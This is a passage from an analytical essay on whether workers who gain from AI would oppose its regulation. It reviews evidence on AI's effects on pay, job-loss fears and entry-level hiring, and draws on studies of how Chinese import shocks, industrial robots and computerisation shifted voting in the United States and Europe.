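If the model is right, AI exposure is a poor guide to who has a stake in AI, because Ana and Ben have the same exposure score. Usage also differs within occupations. In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, Bick and colleagues found that in most occupations fewer than half of workers used generative AI, and that for any given task, at most 70 percent of the people who do it used AI for it. Ana also resigned, so layoff counts don't include her.

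### Easier work, safer jobs and share value

Workers report gains mostly in the work itself, and the evidence for these gains is better than the evidence for gains in pay. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, chatbot users said the tools saved time, improved quality and made them more creative and more satisfied with their jobs. Where employers encouraged chatbots, bought a company version and provided training, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day.

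About 85 percent of AI users put the time they saved into other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks. Some people got extra work from AI without the benefits. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new tasks because of AI, mostly checking whether pupils had used it.

Job data show more security than workers probably feel. Since 2022, workers of every age have been leaving or losing jobs less often, whether or not their occupations are exposed to AI, so the decline can't be attributed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a "low hire, low fire" labour market. A retained worker in such a market is fairly safe, but she has few outside offers to use in asking for a raise. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues in an essay quoted in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) that workers with several offers can demand better pay and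 conditions.

Owners may have gained more than workers, but nobody has measured the split well. The 2025 version of the Danish study (Humlum and Vestergaard) put the average time saved at 3 percent and ruled out pay effects larger than 1 percent. If 3 percent less time meant 3 percent more output, workers received at most a third of the value. The study could not determine whether the rest went to shareholders, to customers or into tasks of little use, because its data on company finances end in 2022. It also cites a survey of several countries in which most firms had adopted generative AI but reported little effect on employment or revenue per worker.

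Share value is the least documented of the four gains. ADP's base-pay figures exclude shares given to staff, and none of these studies covers workers' pension funds or savings. This gap is serious because, in Jacobs and Zamparelli's model, how much automation a worker prefers depends on her capital as well as her wage.

Workers who kept their jobs have so far found some of their work easier. The first of the hypothesis's five links is that these workers gain from AI, and for pay that link is much weaker than people usually assume. Skilled workers did gain modestly from earlier computers, but that took many years, and this evidence covers less than four.

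### Few layoffs and a lot of fear

Workers are much more worried than the layoff figures suggest. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) compare the two in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. For the labour market, they looked at 85 groups of occupations before and after ChatGPT's release, using job advertisements up to February 2025 and a government survey of employment up to late 2025.

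In occupations with 10 percentage points more predicted AI use, job advertisements fell by 2.7 percent relative to others, and the monthly chance of going from a job into unemployment rose by 0.14 points from a base of about 1.1 percent. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The data rule out a fall in advertisements of more than about 8 percent and a rise in the monthly chance of job loss of more than about 0.37 points. A 0.37-point rise would mean about a third more workers losing their jobs each month, so the study rules out mass displacement but could not detect a smaller, still painful increase in job loss.

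One version of the test, which used an exposure score from Anthropic based largely on what people use AI for, did find a statistically significant 11 percent drop in job advertisements. Hartley and colleagues distrust this result because firms that were already cutting costs may have pushed their staff to use AI, which would make AI look responsible for cuts that had other causes.

In a survey of about 25,100 American workers, held in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026, the average worker put the chance of losing her job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent. The average was 25 percent among people who used AI at work and 18 percent among non-users, though non-users were asked only in the last round. For comparison, workers in a 2024 New York Federal Reserve survey put their chance of losing a job for any reason within one year at 13 percent.

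Hartley and colleagues think workers learn to fear AI by using it. Among people in similar occupations with similar backgrounds, those who used AI ten hours more a week put their chance of losing their job 3.2 points higher. Nearly half of the less fearful users had AI help with writing, compared with a third of the more fearful. The more fearful were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics or designing technology, which are often the core of the job. Someone who watches software do the main part of her work may well expect to lose her job, even if no colleague has lost theirs yet. The link could also run the other way, with anxious workers using AI more in the hope of staying useful. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the fears are accurate.

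In the voting example, a retained worker wanted to block the next version of AI if her chance of losing exceeded one in three. The average AI user puts that chance at 25 percent, though about a tenth put it above half. But the example assumed a gain of 10 against a loss of 20. Actual pay gains have been close to zero, and with a gain of 1 and the same loss, the threshold drops to about 5 percent. Some 60 percent of AI users think their risk is at least that high. On current evidence, a self-interested worker who uses AI has more reason to support limits on it than to oppose them.

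### The 1.5 million missing jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, seems at first to contradict Hartley and colleagues. Irwin and Brown report that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs and would have had about 33.4 million had growth continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

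The two findings are fairly consistent. Hartley and colleagues found no clear increase in layoffs, and according to the November report, the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". Total job postings can also hold steady while entry-level postings fall. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

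It is unclear how much of the 1.5 million shortfall is due to AI. The figure assumes that white-collar work would have kept growing at its old pace. The decline began in the spring of 2023, and even two years later only about 30 percent of American workers used generative AI at work, according to Hartley and colleagues. The report's researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap. The shortfall also does not mean that 1.5 million people are out of work, since many will have found other kinds of jobs.

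RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reported that Gina Raimondo, a former Democratic commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, founded it with more than $500 million for education and training. Its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Its mission gives it reason to emphasise the problem, and its partners have reason to prefer training to restrictions on AI.

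Employers give a more positive account. The Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters by the Strada Institute for the Future of Work. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46 percent said their entry-level hiring had risen in 2025 and 13 percent said it had fallen. Because these percentages count employers rather than jobs, total entry-level hiring could still have fallen. For example, if 46 small firms each hired one more trainee and one bank hired two hundred fewer, there would be fewer jobs overall. Executives may also prefer to describe their company as one that hires.

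### Why missing entrants are politically weak

In the ADP data, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 percent, because gains in jobs with little AI exposure offset most of the losses in more exposed jobs. So a typical young person who missed out on an exposed job may still be employed. For example, someone who wanted to be a claims adjuster may work in a shop or a care home, and no official statistic connects her to AI. She has lost the first few years of experience that would have led to the better-paid job, and that loss may matter more at 35 than at 23.

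A graduate who has never worked, unlike a dismissed clerk, has no former employer to bargain with and no union to take up her case. American unemployment benefits generally require a record of earnings, so Senator Wyden's proposal to extend them would not help her. If a law like California's makes dismissals harder, it may encourage employers to cut staff by not replacing people who leave, which would mean fewer openings for her.

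Economists with payroll records for millions of people still disagree about whether AI caused the gap in young people's hiring. A young person who doesn't get a job can therefore hardly be sure that AI is the reason, and she is unlikely to join a campaign for AI rules based only on a suspicion.

People with a voice, including workers who kept their jobs, could speak for young people who cannot get hired. An adjuster may see that nobody under 30 has joined her office for two years, or have a son who cannot find a first job. Whether that leads her to speak up depends on how much she cares about other people's prospects, which payroll records don't measure.

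## Trade-shock studies of voting

Studies of the surge in Chinese imports after 2000 give some idea of how people vote when their neighbours lose work. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010, and many factories in the United States and Western Europe closed. Researchers have compared votes in the places hit hardest with votes elsewhere, and have since used the same method to study industrial robots.

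### How the method works

Chinese imports grew much faster in some industries than in others, so how much a town suffered depended on what it made. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) divide the United States into commuting zones, groups of neighbouring counties that share a labour market. They calculate each industry's growth in imports from China between 2002 and 2010 as a share of what Americans bought from that industry in 1991. For each zone, they multiply each industry's figure by its share of the zone's jobs in 2000 and add up the results.

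Suppose imports from China grew by 20 percent of American furniture purchases but by only 1 percent of aircraft purchases. One town has 10 percent of its jobs in furniture and 2 percent in aircraft, and another has the reverse:

0.10 × 20 + 0.02 × 1 = 2.02

0.02 × 20 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.50

Both towns have 12 percent of their jobs in factories, but the furniture town is four times as exposed. In the real data, the average rise was 0.71 percentage points. The rise was 0.49 points larger in a district at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Most of the American results below compare two such districts.

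Imports from China can also grow because Americans want more furniture. Local furniture factories might then be hiring too, so a simple comparison would understate the damage from Chinese competition. Autor's team therefore uses an instrumental variable, predicting each zone's exposure from its mix of jobs ten years earlier and the growth of Chinese imports into eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. More productive Chinese factories would sell more in all of these countries, but a rise in American demand for furniture would not increase the other countries' imports.

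Finally, they compare the predicted exposure with the change in votes, adjusting for each area's share of factory jobs, population, region and past voting. The estimate would be wrong if something other than Chinese supply affected the same industries in all nine countries at the same time, such as a rise in demand for furniture across rich countries.

### Votes in the United States

In House elections between 2002 and 2010, turnout grew 2.6 percentage points more in the more exposed district, and its chance of electing a Republican rose about 12 percentage points more. Campaign donations from the left grew about 35 percent more there and donations from the right about 23 percent more, with no clear change among moderate donors.

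The Republican share of the vote, however, hardly changed. Autor and colleagues suggest that Republicans gained votes in competitive districts and lost them in safe ones, though these estimates are imprecise. A few points can decide a close seat but not a safe one, so a small national fall in support for AI regulation could also matter a great deal if it were concentrated in close districts.

The same shock made areas with a white majority more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and areas where most residents were Hispanic or non-white more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both kinds of area. Autor and his co-authors warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of false positives, and they call their overall evidence strong but not definitive.

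In presidential elections, the Republican share rose by about one point more in counties more exposed to trade, both from 2000 to 2008 and from 2000 to 2016. Based on these estimates, a trade shock half as large would have given Hillary Clinton Michigan, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and the presidency in 2016. This calculation assumes that trade affected the election only through local vote shares.

### Votes in Western Europe and the Brexit referendum

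Colantone and Stanig (2017), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, used a similar method for 76 elections in 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. They measured exposure as the growth in Chinese imports per worker in each of 198 regions, and used Chinese imports into the United States as the instrument. They measured ideology by scoring each party's manifesto and combining the scores with local vote shares. More exposed regions moved to the right and towards nationalist parties, and radical-right parties gained votes.

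*Global Competition and Brexit* (Colantone and Stanig, 2016) compared how 167 regions of England, Scotland and Wales voted in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Where Chinese imports per worker were about 140 euros higher (one standard deviation), the Leave share was almost two percentage points higher. Leave won nationally by almost four points. *Not so far east?* (Nicoli, Walters and Reinl, 2021) replicated the finding and showed that imports from Central and Eastern Europe also raised the Leave vote.

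Exposure explains only part of the difference between places. In Wales, the model predicts a gap of 4.5 points between the heavily exposed Gwent Valleys and the lightly exposed Cardiff area, but the actual gap was 16.

The Brexit data also cover people who resemble retained workers. Colantone and Stanig used a survey of about 31,000 people, taken just before the referendum. Service workers in exposed regions, whose jobs did not compete directly with Chinese imports, shifted towards Leave about as much as other workers. The same was true of service and public-sector workers in the study of Western Europe. These workers seem to have voted partly in response to what had happened to their region.

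The researchers call this sociotropic voting. But when a factory closes, the bank loses customers too, so the clerk may have been worried about her own job. In the British data, the import shock did not have this effect on retired people, who have no job to lose. This fits self-interest better than concern for the region, although older people were already more likely to vote Leave and so had less room to shift.

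Workers who kept their jobs in places hurt by Chinese imports did not become content with the change. Most of them had gained nothing from the imports except cheaper goods, so this is only weak evidence against the hypothesis that workers who keep their jobs become defenders of AI.

### Places that gained from trade

Workers whose jobs depend on exports are a better parallel for workers who gain from AI. *Winners and Losers in International Trade* (Jensen, Quinn and Weymouth, 2017) compares American counties by the kinds of jobs they had. In presidential elections, the incumbent party gained vote share in counties with many high-skilled jobs in goods and services that can be sold abroad, and lost vote share in counties with many low-skilled manufacturing workers.

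Counties that gained from exports rewarded the president's party, which is not the same as voting for free trade. If AI worked the same way, areas that prospered from it would help the president's party whatever its position on AI. This would weaken regulation only if that party opposed regulating AI. The county data also can't show whether the exporters themselves changed their votes or their neighbours did.

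Studies of import competition are much less informative about winners. Autor and colleagues left out American exports to China because their instrument predicts those exports poorly, and because imports from China were nearly five times as large as American manufacturing exports to it. Their estimates also only compare more exposed counties with less exposed ones. The Republican share of the presidential vote fell by 3.5 points on average between 2000 and 2008, so a typical exposed county moved towards the Democrats, but by about a point less than a county with little exposure. Part of that difference could come from less exposed counties that prospered and became more Democratic.

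Winners can also organise. In February 2016, almost 200 British business leaders, including top managers of 36 of the 100 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, signed an open letter in favour of staying in the European Union. Smaller firms were more divided. This pattern fits Olson's theory. But managers of large firms have only one vote each in a referendum. They would probably have more influence over the wording of a bill, which few voters follow.

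### Trade votes in Congress

Feigenbaum and Hall's *How Legislators Respond to Localized Economic Shocks* (2015) provides the closest evidence that an economic shock can affect legislation. It examined how members of Congress from districts exposed to Chinese imports voted on bills. According to Autor and colleagues' summary, exposure raised members' support for protectionist trade bills by the same amount in safe Democratic and safe Republican districts, and by about twice as much in competitive districts.

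Legislators changed their votes even though voters had not punished them. Up to the Congress elected in 2008, incumbents in exposed districts were no more likely than other incumbents to lose or to face a primary challenger, and their vote shares did not fall. They may have changed their votes to avoid punishment, which would explain why the effect was largest in competitive districts. Election results alone would not have shown the change in legislators' votes.

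The members did not systematically change their votes on issues other than trade. If AI has a similar effect, a representative whose district has lost office jobs might vote for workplace AI rules without changing position on frontier-safety rules. The last of the hypothesis's five links, between workplace experience and safety law, would then be weak whether workers gain or lose from AI.

Elections can still affect a wider range of laws by changing who sits in Congress. Autor and his co-authors found that exposed districts were no more likely to elect Republicans until 2010, when many candidates from the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, won seats. Those members had views on many issues besides trade. By then most of the growth in Chinese imports was over, so the change in Congress came years after the shock began. If AI follows the same pattern, its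 largest effects on elections could be years away.

### Compensation for people who lost

Governments can also compensate people who lose from trade. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American government certified workers who had lost their jobs because of foreign competition and gave them training and income support. Yotam Margalit's *Costly Jobs* (2011) used the programme's records to compare places with similar losses but different amounts of help. The president's party lost more votes over job losses caused by foreign competition than over other job losses. But between 2000 and 2004, trade-related job losses reduced the president's vote less where the government had certified more of the affected workers.

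This suggests that compensation reduces the anger, but the government did not grant certifications at random. Places with active unions or helpful employers may have filed more successful applications and may also have differed politically. Margalit measured votes for the president, so his results don't show whether the people who received help became more favourable to trade.

Colantone and Stanig argue that people who lose from trade turn to protectionism when they stop believing they will be compensated. In this account, voters doubt it because companies that can move abroad are hard to tax, and because politicians who promise help in exchange for support for free trade can break the promise afterwards, as Fernandez and Rodrik also warned. Parties on the radical right then offered voters barriers to trade, often together with lower taxes and a smaller welfare state. Colantone and Stanig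 do not test this interpretation directly with their voting results, but they cite earlier studies in which people in exposed groups supported open trade more where the welfare state was generous.

If the same holds for AI, compensating workers who lose their jobs could reduce support for workplace AI rules. A dismissed clerk who received a year of income and a place on a training course would have less reason to campaign against the software that replaced her. Politicians who want to avoid regulating AI would then have a reason to support bills such as Senator Wyden's and Senator Kelly's.

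### Doubts about the hardest-hit communities

Some recent work questions whether the communities that lost most to trade turned against it. *People not Places* (Ansolabehere and Aviña, 2025) combined about 642,000 responses to American surveys from 2006 to 2023. It used roughly 300 questions to score people's views on trade, immigration, international cooperation and the military, then checked whether those views differed in places that globalisation had hurt.

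Ansolabehere and Aviña found that almost every link between a county's exposure to trade and its residents' views was too small to matter. Unemployment did not predict opposition to trade, and manufacturing workers were only moderately less favourable to globalisation than others. Income and education, which economists often use to separate winners from trade from losers, had small effects at most. Party and ideology predicted views on immigration strongly and views on trade more modestly. Ansolabehere and Aviña conclude that politicians turned globalisation into a partisan issue and voters followed them.

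Their study measures attitudes at one point in time and uses simple associations, without an instrument, so it doesn't directly contradict the voting results. A worker whose factory has closed can vote against the president without changing her mind about tariffs, and a member of Congress can support a tariff because a local employer asked for it. Averages can also hide change among a small group. If a tenth of a county's adults lose work because of imports and a fifth of those turn against trade, opposition in the county rises by only two points.

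But the British and European results for service workers suggest that whole communities reacted. If so, average attitudes should have moved more than Ansolabehere and Aviña found, at least in the United States, which makes the two kinds of study hard to reconcile. Perhaps economic damage mainly makes voters want a change of government, and parties decide what that change means for trade. Views on AI regulation would then depend less on who gained or lost at work than on which party took up the issue.

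### How far the comparison with AI goes

Autor and colleagues point out that losses from imports were concentrated in particular factory towns and mostly among less-educated men, whereas earlier technological change affected rich cities full of professionals as well as factory towns. They suggest that this concentration made the trade losses more visible and gave them more political force.

If 10,000 job losses fall equally on five congressional districts, each representative has 2,000 constituents who lost their jobs, compared with about 23 if the losses are spread evenly over all 435 districts. AI job losses could still be concentrated in cities with many insurers, banks or software firms, but AI is unlikely to suddenly close a town's main employer.

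Ties between places could make up for some of this. Mastrosavvas's *Social Networks and Brexit* found that, across 143 regions in England and Wales, support for Leave was also higher where people had many online connections to regions exposed to Chinese imports. A parent in a seaside town may care deeply about a daughter in London who cannot find her first job.

Voters hurt by trade could also blame a foreign country. Studies cited by Autor and his co-authors found that legislators from districts hit harder by Chinese imports were more likely to support bills rebuking China. American workers who lose office jobs to AI will mostly lose them to products made by American companies. Foreign competition is also an argument against regulating AI, because opponents can say that strict rules would help Chinese developers catch up. A tariff acts directly on imports, but there is no equally obvious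 policy for jobs that employers never advertise because of AI.

Losses from AI are harder to see than losses from trade. A factory closure produces layoffs, and Trade Adjustment Assistance could certify only identifiable workers. A programme modelled on it would miss most of the people who have probably lost from AI so far, because firms never hired them. It therefore could not soften their anger as trade assistance seems to have done for laid-off factory workers.

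Young graduates also differ politically from the factory workers who lost their jobs to imports. The same trade shock helped conservative Republicans in some areas and liberal Democrats in others, so nobody can infer from these studies which way graduates would turn. They might blame AI companies, immigration, the government or their universities. In Britain, the import shock worsened people's attitudes to immigration, while the number of immigrants in a region had no clear relationship with those attitudes. Voters who lose from AI could likewise demand rules on something other than AI.

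## Studies of robots, computers and voting

Studies of how robots and computers changed votes are a closer parallel to AI than the trade studies are, because employers choose to install these machines, as they do AI, while imports come from foreign rivals. Most of these studies concern people who lost out from the technology, but a large British study concerns people who kept working and earned more, which makes it especially important for the hypothesis.

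### Robots and the 2016 American election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether industrial robots helped Donald Trump win. In their data, an industrial robot is a machine that needs no operator and can be reprogrammed for different tasks, such as welding or packing. They measured each area's exposure as the trade studies did, but replaced imports with the growth in robots per thousand workers in 19 industries between 2011 and 2015. Then they compared how much the Republican share of the two-party vote rose between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. The average rise was 5.9 points.

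Frey and colleagues found that, before adjustments, the Republican share rose 1.3 points more in a county at the 75th percentile of robot exposure than in one at the 25th. The gap fell to about 0.4 points when they compared counties within the same state and adjusted for education, ethnicity, unemployment, factory jobs, routine jobs and Chinese imports.

The preferred estimate, about 0.9 points, uses an instrument that replaces each area's mix of industries in 2011 with its mix in 1980, which is less likely to reflect recent local troubles. But the instrument still relies on American firms' purchases of robots. If carmakers bought robots while also closing plants for other reasons, some of the damage from the closures would be counted as an effect of robots. A second instrument, based on robot adoption in ten European countries, should avoid this problem, but with all the adjustments it was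 too weak to be useful. Its estimate was about five times as large, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Frey and colleagues also calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan if exposure to robots had grown 10 percent less. If it had grown 95 percent less, she would also have won Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and so the presidency, though her lead in Pennsylvania would have been only a hundredth of a percentage point. Autor and his co-authors named the same three states in their calculation about Chinese imports. Both calculations could be right, because the election was so close that any factor that shifted the vote by a point in those states could have decided it. For the same reason, neither calculation shows that robots or imports were the main cause of the result.

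Trump barely mentioned technology in his campaign. He promised to bring back jobs in mining and manufacturing, and Frey and colleagues doubt that many voters took this as a promise to restrict automation. Yet in a 2017 Pew Research Center survey that they cite, 58 percent of Americans wanted a limit on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines, even if the machines did the work better and more cheaply. So although places that lost jobs to robots changed how they voted, the election did not become a choice about whether to restrict robots.

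Frey and colleagues argue that resistance to machines depends on how widely people share the gains. Between 1780 and 1840, output per British worker rose by 46 percent but real wages by only 14 percent, and workers burned mills and smashed looms. In twentieth-century America, telephone operators and dockworkers lost their jobs to machines too, but most workers could move to better-paid jobs and resistance was milder. This supports the hypothesis that people who gain from a technology stop fighting it. But the two cases come from different countries and centuries, and they also differed in who could vote.

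### Robots and the radical right in Western Europe

A person's current job can be a misleading guide to whether robots have harmed them. A man who would once have worked in a car plant may now deliver parcels, and a survey would record him as a driver hardly affected by robots. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, therefore estimate which job each person would probably have had before robots spread, using characteristics such as age, sex and education and the jobs that similar people used to have. They combine this estimate with a score for how easily machines can do each job and with the pace of robot adoption in the country at the time.

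Suppose that men like the driver used to have a 50 percent chance of assembly work, with an automation score of 0.8, and a 50 percent chance of delivery work, with a score of 0.2. His score is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

A woman with a degree in the same town might have had a 5 percent chance of assembly work and a 95 percent chance of teaching, which has a score of 0.1. Her own score is about 0.14. If the country then adopts robots twice as fast, both people's scores double, and so does the gap between them.

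Anelli and colleagues applied this measure to voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. According to a summary from Bocconi University, where all three work, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th. Average support for these parties was only about 5 percent. In northern France in 2002, where exposure was especially unequal, the gap between the most and least exposed people reached 6.5 points. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and were less satisfied with the government and with democracy.

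The result held after adjustments for hostility to immigration, traditional values and fear of losing status. But less-educated men in industrial regions have many reasons to vote for the radical right, and the estimate is reliable only if the adjustments account for them. The measure also gives workers with the same background the same score whether the car plant dismissed them, kept them or never hired them. It therefore covers people who were never hired, whom most studies leave out, but it can't show whether workers who kept their jobs reacted differently.

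In *We Were The Robots*, an earlier version of the research, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) found that left-wing parties gained nothing from exposure to automation and that mainstream left parties may have lost votes. They suggest that voters who lost from robots no longer believed promises of compensation, as Colantone and Stanig had suggested for trade. Robots had also weakened the unions that used to connect factory workers to left-wing parties, by reducing the number of factory workers who could join. Radical-right parties made a general promise of protection, which sometimes included a tax on firms that adopted robots but more often concerned trade and immigration.

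Di Tella and Rodrik found that people preferred protection from imports even when technology or weak demand had caused the job losses. This is the misplaced blame that the review summarised by IFOW warned of.

Not all the evidence shows a move away from the left. *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, by Jane Gingrich, combined 20 rounds of an international survey and found that workers exposed to technological change were more likely to vote both for the mainstream left and for right-wing populists. How much countries compensated workers made little difference, and where spending and labour-market regulation did matter, they increased both kinds of voting. Margalit, by contrast, found that help for laid-off American workers reduced the president's loss of votes. Gingrich compared countries that differ in many ways besides their welfare systems, while Margalit compared places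 within one country, so his result is probably the better guide to what a new programme would do in the United States.

Paying for such a programme may be easier with automation than with trade. Colantone points out in the Bocconi summary that import competition ruined entire industrial districts, whereas firms that adopt robots tend to be successful and could in principle finance redistribution. An insurer that earns more after installing AI could do the same.

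### Workers who kept their jobs and feared decline

The thirty people in the insurance office who earn the same as before and have a longer queue of work kept their jobs but gained nothing. Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, studied people in a similar position, routine workers such as machine operators and bookkeepers. Their work follows set procedures that a machine could learn, and they make up 25 to 30 percent of the workforce in rich countries.

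The number of routine jobs has fallen sharply, mostly because employers didn't replace workers who retired. Many routine workers therefore stay in their jobs until retirement, which Kurer calls "surviving". American payroll data show a very similar pattern for AI, with few dismissals and less hiring of young people.

Kurer used surveys to follow routine workers in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom for years, comparing what happened to them with how their politics changed. Losing a job led workers to make economic demands, while staying in a shrinking occupation made them worry about their place in society and find nostalgic and socially conservative messages more appealing. Support for right-wing populist parties came from a sense of decline relative to other people, not from unemployment or poverty.

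In an LSE article, Kurer and Bruno Palier explain that such workers matter politically because they have permanent contracts, earn more than the lowest wages and are numerous enough to affect elections. Kurer and Palier think research on insiders and outsiders, the tradition Rueda's work belongs to, misses these workers because it concentrates on outsiders' problems and overlooks insiders' fear of becoming outsiders. In European survey data they cite, the people most likely to vote for the radical right faced a high risk of automation and had incomes that were just enough, or not quite enough, to last the month.

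This seriously weakens the idea that workers who keep their jobs become content. In the insurance office, the eighteen adjusters' raises may even make the other thirty feel worse, since they now earn less than colleagues who used to be their equals. A firm that concentrates the gains from AI could therefore leave more of its retained workers discontented than satisfied.

But discontented workers do not necessarily support regulation. The routine workers in these studies turned to parties that promised to restore an earlier way of life but, as Kurer and Palier note, offered hardly any concrete policies. Kurer also suggests that traditional welfare policy might do little to win these voters back, because they have not lost a job or an income that benefits could replace. Workplace AI rules might suit them better, since limits on monitoring or workload would change the jobs they still have, but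 the researchers did not ask them about such rules.

### British workers who gained from computers

Gallego and colleagues looked directly at workers who gain from new technology. Their data come from two linked British surveys that interview the same people every year, and cover 61,071 people aged 18 to 64 between 1997 and 2017. They measured how digital each person's industry was each year by dividing the value of its computers, communications equipment, software and databases by its number of employees. This measure covers the whole economy, whereas more than 90 percent of British robots in 2017 were in manufacturing.

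The measure rises when firms buy computers and when they employ fewer people. An industry with £40 million of equipment and 10,000 workers has £4,000 per worker. If it cuts 2,000 jobs and buys nothing, it has £5,000 per worker. The researchers report their results per £1,000 increase in this measure, which can therefore come from new software, job cuts or both.

Their fixed effects compare a worker with herself only while she stays in one industry. If she works in banking from 2001 to 2006 and then in teaching, she has one baseline for her banking years and another for her teaching years. The method then tests whether her pay or politics changed more in the years when her industry was digitalising faster than usual. It also removes anything that affected everyone in a given year, such as a recession or a national swing to one party.

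This makes the comparison more convincing but leaves out two kinds of effect. If computers had moved the whole country's politics in one direction, the study would not detect it. It also doesn't count what people gain by moving to another industry, because they start there with a new baseline. In the payroll data on AI, the few visible raises went to people who changed employer or occupation. A study of AI with this design could miss the raises of those who also changed industry.

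An extra £1,000 of computing capital per worker raised graduates' net pay by about £0.40 an hour, or £768 a year. It cut the pay of workers without qualifications by about £0.16 an hour, or £312 a year, and made them slightly more likely to be unemployed at the next survey interview. About 39 percent of workers in 2015 had a university degree or another higher qualification and gained without any extra risk of unemployment, while roughly a fifth, those with the lowest qualifications, clearly lost.

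The political effects followed a similar pattern. The same £1,000 raised Conservative support by about 0.6 percentage points among the highly educated and raised turnout by 0.64 points among graduates. Conservative support fell among the least educated. The effects on Labour support were too small and uncertain to interpret.

The table gives results from the detailed regressions, which differ slightly from the figures above because they also adjust for region. "Unclear" means the effect was not distinguishable from zero.

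| Highest qualification | Share of sample | Change in hourly pay | Conservative support (points) | Support for the governing party (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University degree | 27% | +£0.35 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| Other higher qualification, such as nursing | 12% | +£0.19 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| A-levels (exams at about 18) | 24% | +£0.05 | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| GCSEs (exams at about 16) | 22% | unclear | unclear | +0.7 |
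| Other qualifications | 8% | −£0.14 | unclear | unclear |
| None | 7% | −£0.19 | −0.6 | unclear |

People with A-levels gained only 5 pence an hour, a seventh of what graduates gained, and their risk of unemployment rose slightly. Yet their support for the Conservatives and for the governing party rose about as much as graduates' did. If pay were the whole explanation, their politics should have changed much less. They may have valued other things about working in a digital industry, such as easier work or a sense of having good prospects. Barcelona School of Economics' *Digitalization*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, mentions that good experiences of economic change might make people more favourable to markets. This matters for AI because workers so far report that it has made their work easier more often than that it has raised their pay.

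The effects are small. Weighted by the size of each group in the table, an extra £1,000 per worker raised Conservative support across the workforce by about 0.3 points. If support for AI regulation fell by as much, nobody would notice it in a poll. Gallego and colleagues point out that these are short-term effects and could accumulate. If they added up, Conservative support among graduates in an industry that gained £5,000 per worker over a decade would rise by about three points.

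### Gratitude to whoever governs

Among graduates, support rose most for the governing party, by 1.5 points, more than twice the rise for the Conservatives. Gallego and colleagues counted Labour as the governing party until May 2010 and the Conservatives afterwards, together with the Liberal Democrats during the 2010 to 2015 coalition.

The researchers split the data at May 2010 and found no clear Conservative gain from digitalisation while the party was in opposition. Their explanation is that satisfied workers reward the government and also prefer parties that favour markets. Under a Conservative government, both motives help the Conservatives, whereas under Labour they conflict and largely cancel out. The estimates for each period are imprecise, so this explanation is plausible but not firmly established.

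If satisfied workers mainly respond by voting for the incumbent government, their effect on AI regulation depends on that government's policy. Workers who gain from AI under a government that regulates it might well vote to keep that government and its rules. Where an AI safety law already exists, as in California with SB 53, a preference for the status quo could even protect it.

### Whether computers were the cause

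The government might have subsidised computers in a favoured industry and won its workers' votes by doing so. Computing and support for the government would then rise together even if the computers had no effect on anyone's politics. To avoid this problem, Gallego and colleagues used an instrument similar to the one in the trade studies. They predicted each British industry's digitalisation from the stock of computing equipment in the same American industry, since British subsidies have little influence on what American firms buy. The method assumes that American computing affects British workers' politics only through British computing.

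With the instrument, the effects on graduates were larger but much less precisely estimated, with Conservative support rising by 2.2 points and support for the governing party by 2.9. The researchers suggest that British policy or union pressure may have softened the effects of digitalisation, or that the American data measure computing more accurately. One weakness is that they divided the American equipment by the number of British employees, so the instrument still reflects British hiring and firing.

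The evidence that losers moved away from the Conservatives is weaker than the evidence that winners moved towards them. With the instrument, the estimated change in Conservative support among workers without qualifications went from a fall to a slight and very uncertain rise.

Digital industries might also pay more simply because they are thriving, whatever they invest in. The researchers tested this by looking at investment in everything except computing, which predicted none of the changes in pay or politics.

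Support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), a right-wing populist party that campaigned to leave the European Union, rose among workers without qualifications when their industry digitalised. But the surveys recorded UKIP support only from 2013, and these workers made up about 4 percent of the sample from then on. Gallego and colleagues call the effect impressive in size but very imprecisely estimated, and advise caution.

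### From party support to views on regulation

Graduates whose pay rose and who then voted Conservative were not choosing between more and less regulation of computers, because neither Labour nor the Conservatives had made that a major issue. Gallego and colleagues found that digital technology was a marginal issue in recent British party manifestos. Labour's manifestos gave it particularly little attention, and the Conservatives' said somewhat more, almost all of it positive.

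Gallego and colleagues also stress that workers need not connect their raise with computers for it to affect their vote. A person who feels better off may just be more satisfied with the government. The hypothesis about AI also requires workers to credit AI, the second of its five links, because a worker who does not know that AI raised her pay has no reason to defend AI in particular. The British result could hold in full even if that link fails.

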